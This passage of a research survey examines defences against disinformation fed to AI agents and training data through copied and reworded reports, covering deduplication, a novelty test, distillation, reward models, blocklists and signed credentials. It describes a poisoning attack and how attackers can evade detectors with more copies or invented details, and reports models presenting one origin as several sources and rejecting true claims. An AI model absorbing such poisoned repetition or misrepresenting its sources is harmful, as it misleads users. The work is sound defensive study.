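Each simulated stream covered 30 days and contained 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine updates to known facts, and 171 lies. One, two or three independent sources reported each true claim. Each lie had one original report and ten word-for-word copies. The reports were single sentences, too short for the text detector. The simulation instead linked each copy to its chain 92% of the time, the rate the detector had achieved on trimmed news reprints.

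| Judge | Lies accepted: all reports | Lies accepted: one per chain | Truths accepted: all reports | Truths accepted: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies lowered the acceptance rate by 10 to 24 percentage points for lies and by at most 4.2 points for truths. With phi4 as the judge, the share of lies about invented people that the learner picked up fell from 83% to 51%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it fell only from 88% to 87%, because Gemini usually accepts a claim from a single report, and removing the other ten then makes no difference.

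Removing copies doesn't make up for a poor judge either. When Llama 3.2 was given every report, it rejected so many true claims that 41% of the claims it accepted were false, compared with 25% if it had accepted everything. Removing the copies lowered Llama's figure to 33%, which is still worse than having no judge.

The copies did harm by making the judge more likely to accept a lie, and they had little further effect once the judge had accepted it. Without a judge, the learner absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report and 83% when it accepted each claim only once. The system also replayed earlier claims during training, so the learner could still see a claim several times after accepting it once. Even so, the result suggests that deduplicating training data gives little protection against a false claim if one version remains.

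The simulation did not test one weakness of the rule. If another newspaper reprinted the corrected ferry story, a detector would link it to the first version because the texts are almost the same, and the judge would receive only the earlier report with the outdated figure of 4,000. A safer program would check whether the reports in a chain give different figures before discarding any of them.

### Counting chains without a judge

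A simpler rule is to accept any claim that appears in two separate chains. In the simulation, this rule accepted 57% of the copied lies and only half of the true claims.

That 57% matches the chance that a detector that catches 92% of copies misses at least one of ten (1 − 0.92¹⁰). A missed copy passes as a new source. An attacker can raise the chance of a miss to 81% by publishing 20 copies.

The rule also blocks every true story that only one outlet has reported. When 80% of the truths in the stream had a single source, the rule accepted 22% of all truths. An agent that followed it would ignore the *Harbour Post*'s exclusive until a second reporter confirmed the story. Counting reports instead of chains was worse, since a threshold of three reports accepted every copied lie and a quarter of the truths.

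### Recognising reworded copies

The text detector can't link copies that a language model has reworded, so Metales and colleagues developed a second test. A rewritten article usually keeps the names, dates and numbers of the original, while a reporter who covers the same event independently tends to find new ones. Software extracts these items, along with quotations, from both articles. The novelty of a later report r compared with an earlier report o is

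N(r | o) = (number of items in r that are not in o) ÷ (number of items in r).

The test flags r as a copy if N is below 0.4. Suppose a reworded ferry story repeats the company, the consumer office, 4,000 passengers and £12 from the original, and adds the name of a town. One of its five items is new, so N is 0.2 and the test flags it. If an independent report names the company and the office but adds a passenger, a harbour official and a different total, three of its five items are new, so N is 0.6 and the report counts as a new source.

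| Later report | Share flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Reworded by phi4 | 91% |
| Reworded by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Reworded by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Reworded by phi4, with invented details added | 74% |
| Journalist's reworking of material that both outlets used | 17% (11 of 63) |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% (1 of 100) |

The novelty test does badly on journalists' reworkings of agency stories and press releases because reporters usually add names and figures. The median novelty of these articles was 0.57, close to the 0.68 of independent reports. Comparing five-word runs works better here because some reworked articles keep long passages of the source. Given one reworked article and one independent report, that comparison identifies the reworked one about 90% of the time, compared with a little over 60% for the novelty test.

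Software that compares meaning can mistake independent reports of the same event for rewrites, because they mean nearly the same thing. When each method was set to flag 5% of a mixed set of comparison articles, the meaning-based models caught 46–75% of phi4's plain rewrites and the novelty test caught 91%.

The novelty test also does not take into account what an article says about the people and numbers in it, so "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same items. Because items must match exactly, the test counts accidental errors as new reporting. The scraper's software raised the page's novelty by changing "£12" to "12%".

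Metales and colleagues then ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles, into which they had inserted the test claims.

| How the claim spread | phi4: all reports | phi4: one per chain | Llama 3.2: all reports | Llama 3.2: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, word-for-word copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lie, reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lie, reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
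| Lie, two coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

These results are better than the simulation's for two reasons. The first row overstates the text detector's performance because the researchers had used the same detector to find those copied articles. The novelty test's misses also tend to fall in the same networks. In a trial with 20 networks of ten reworded copies each, at least one copy escaped in 15% of the networks, compared with the 46% expected if misses at the same rate were independent. The calculation behind the 57% can therefore be too pessimistic. But when phi4 also invented details, at least one copy escaped in half of the networks.

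The protection also reduced Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims by ten points. Repetition had been increasing its acceptance of true claims as well as false ones.

### Sources that coordinate

These defences don't help when two outlets agree on a falsehood and each writes its own article. The rule that accepts a claim if it comes from two chains let in 99% of such lies.

Metales and colleagues suggest looking outside the text, at who owns the outlets, when they publish, which agencies they credit and which errors they share. The study of paid articles in China used such signals, but it needed accounts' publication histories, which an agent answering one question rarely has. An easier improvement is to let the judge withhold its verdict until more evidence arrives. That would delay some true news, and patient colluders could still supply the extra evidence.

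### Training a model to ignore repetition

Another approach is to leave the copies in place and change the model. Schuster and colleagues had found that a repeated table could outweigh a better source. They tried to remove this tendency from Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, by training a "student" version of it with a frozen "teacher" version.

1. The teacher reads two conflicting tables from named sources and gives a probability for each answer.
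2. The student reads the same two tables, and also a second prompt in which one of them appears twice.
3. Training pushes both of the student's answers towards the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the teacher gives the government's version a probability of 0.7, and the student gives it 0.4 after seeing the rival table twice. The second term penalises that drop. The first term stops the student from solving the problem by abandoning its preferences among sources.

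The researchers trained the student on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and individuals, then tested it on governments and social media users, which it had not seen in training. When the government's table conflicted with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of its original preference. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

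The tested model also had a prompt telling it to consider credibility, so these figures measure the combined effect of the training and the prompt. They come from one small model and exact duplicates, and reworded copies are harder to handle. The opposite error also needs testing, since a model that has learned to disregard agreement between sources might give too little weight to an independent second report.

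### Rewarding independent sources

Training can also target how an agent cites evidence. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed a check for correctness, but 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to a single origin. Training that rewards only correctness would fully reward those answers.

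The researchers therefore built a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. It works through up to six questions:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two of the cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages trace back to at least two independent origins?
4. If the retrieved pages conflict, does the answer notice?
5. Does the answer describe the agreement without overstating it, or say which sources disagree?
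6. If there is a conflict, does the answer weigh the sources by authority, date and consistency?

The score is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it fails none. The best version, with 4 billion parameters, gave the correct score in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3% before training. It uses little enough compute to score every answer while another model trains.

Zhao and colleagues then used these scores as the only reward in training a model to write answers from a fixed set of pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the model's answers to 512 questions before and after training. The mean score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, but much of the gain came from the model citing any source at all.

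| Where the answer stopped | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: no valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| Question 2: one supporting page | 42 | 4 |
| Question 3: several pages, one origin | 123 | 172 |
| Later, or passed everything | 161 | 316 |

After training, more answers presented one origin as several sources, because far more answers reached the third question. Among those that reached it, the failure rate fell from 43% to 35%. A third of all answers still had this fault, even though the training specifically penalised it.

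The setup partly explains this, because the model couldn't search again. When every page it had came from one origin, no honest answer could pass the third question. An agent free to look for a second source might do better. The scores measure how an answer uses its pages, not whether it is true, and Zhao and colleagues say their method should accompany a check for correctness. Most of their data are in Chinese and come from one service.

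### Lists of excluded sites

Developers can also exclude sites they already distrust, either from training data or from search results. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a training filter for a model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. Tilde removed sites on blacklists aimed at propaganda domains, such as those that Latvia's media regulator restricts, but still found pro-Kremlin propaganda in the remaining text. It then used software to sort the Russian-language documents into 200 topics and deleted all documents in topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

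The topic filter is crude because it deletes accurate war reporting along with the propaganda, so the model learns fewer facts in Russian that could counter a false claim later. The filter also applied only to Russian text, although the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages. The paper's five benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension, and general and exam knowledge, so they don't measure whether the filter reduced propaganda in the model's answers.

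A list used to filter training data has to be right the first time. DFRLab points out that a developer can block a site from a model's searches at any time, but has no similar remedy for text already in the training data.

For searches, GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites attributed to hostile states. It tested a list of 191 sites with Claude. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers had listed sites in their search results; with it, only one did. The number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim was about the same in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34). The list filtered the search results as intended, but the trial was too small to show whether the answers got better or worse.

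NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reports a much stronger result. NewsGuard combined its reliability ratings of 35,000 publishers with its feed of debunked claims, and tested the resulting system with 30 prompts about Russian falsehoods. Ten leading chatbots repeated the falsehoods 20% of the time, while NewsGuard's system never did.

NewsGuard sells both datasets, and the test favours them. If its feed already contained debunks of the 30 claims, the system had been given the answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle new claims, which are the most likely to fall into a data void. It also doesn't show how much the site ratings contributed, because NewsGuard tested them together with the debunks.

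Blocklists go out of date quickly. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that NewsGuard had counted 150 Pravda sites in March 2025, and by December NewsGuard counted more than 200. A blocklist from March would have missed at least a quarter of the December network. Blocking RT's own site also does not block the roughly 400 other domains that carried its articles.

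An official sanctions list works as a defence only if someone applies it. The European Union has sanctioned RT and Sputnik since 2022, but a Reporters Without Borders investigation found that most AI chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

Someone must also decide which sites belong on a list, and that decision is political. In December 2025, the US government barred Clare Melford, chief executive of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), from the country. Poynter (2026) reports that the policy behind the ban targets foreigners whom the government considers "complicit in censoring Americans". In *Giving Advertisers Choice is Free Market Capitalism, not Censorship* (2026), Melford calls the government's description of GDI's work inaccurate.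 A federal court suspended the policy in July 2026 while the case continues, according to *A milestone for GDI’s free speech* (GDI, 2026).

The court case won't settle which sites deserve exclusion. An exclusion list for AI agents has less visible effects than one for advertisers, because users can't see which pages their assistant never opened. Publishing the list, with reasons and a way to appeal, would make mistakes easier to find, but it would also tell propagandists which of their domains to replace.

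### Signed content credentials

Publishers could attach a page's history to the page, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, the publisher's software creates a manifest, a set of signed statements about who made a piece of content, how they edited it and whether they used AI. The manifest includes a code calculated from the content, which no longer matches if somebody changes the content. Changing the manifest itself makes its signature invalid.

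An agent with a signed copy of the ferry article could tell that "12%" was not in the original. But a scraper can leave out the manifest instead of forging a signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that publishers choose whether to add credentials, and that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them.

Text is harder to sign than photographs because a plain text file has no separate place for a manifest. The software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* can put the manifest in a web page's code, in a block of comments, or in invisible characters within the text. C2PA also allows publishers to store manifests in a separate online repository.

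| Where the manifest is | What scraping probably does to it |
|---|---|
| In the web page's code | It disappears when a program extracts only the article's text |
| In invisible characters | It may survive exact copying, but not rewriting or a filter that removes such characters |
| In a separate repository | The scraper can't delete it, but the agent needs a way to match the copied text to the record |

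These expectations are based on how the methods work, not on trials with scrapers. The library's developers say that the invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but this is an easier test than scraping. A developer who strips invisible characters to block hidden instructions would also strip the credentials.

Agents also have to read the credentials. Egami (2026) writes in *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content* that agents currently have no way to verify the reliability of AI-generated web content, and proposes signed records of the model and prompt behind each text. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a web standard for declaring where a page's content originated, what it derives from and how much human oversight it received. Both are designs and do not show that deployed agents check such records. Publishers are also at an early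 stage. In July 2026, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, was still answering basic questions from media organisations considering credentials (IPTC, 2026).

Until most publishers sign their work, a missing credential is only weak evidence that a page is a copy. If 2% of original articles have a credential and no scraped copies do, finding none multiplies the odds that a page is a copy by 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. If 90% of originals had one, the factor would be 10. Early adopters therefore gain little protection from scrapers until many other publishers sign their work too.

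An article with a valid credential can still be false. C2PA (2025) says that its credentials don't show whether the provenance information is true, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses the difference between a file's history and whether its content represents real events. For example, the *Harbour Post*'s article from Monday would have a valid signature even though it gave the wrong number of passengers.

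An ordinary link to the original would be more useful in that case. An agent that followed the sister paper's credit to the *Harbour Post* would find the corrected figure of 1,400 without cryptography. This works only if the copier has kept the credit and the publisher lets the agent in. Scrapers commonly remove credits, and paywalls and crawler blocks keep agents out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a note about a shared source as a warning and rejected true claims along with false ones. A developer would therefore also have to teach an agent to count copied reports as one source rather than reject them.
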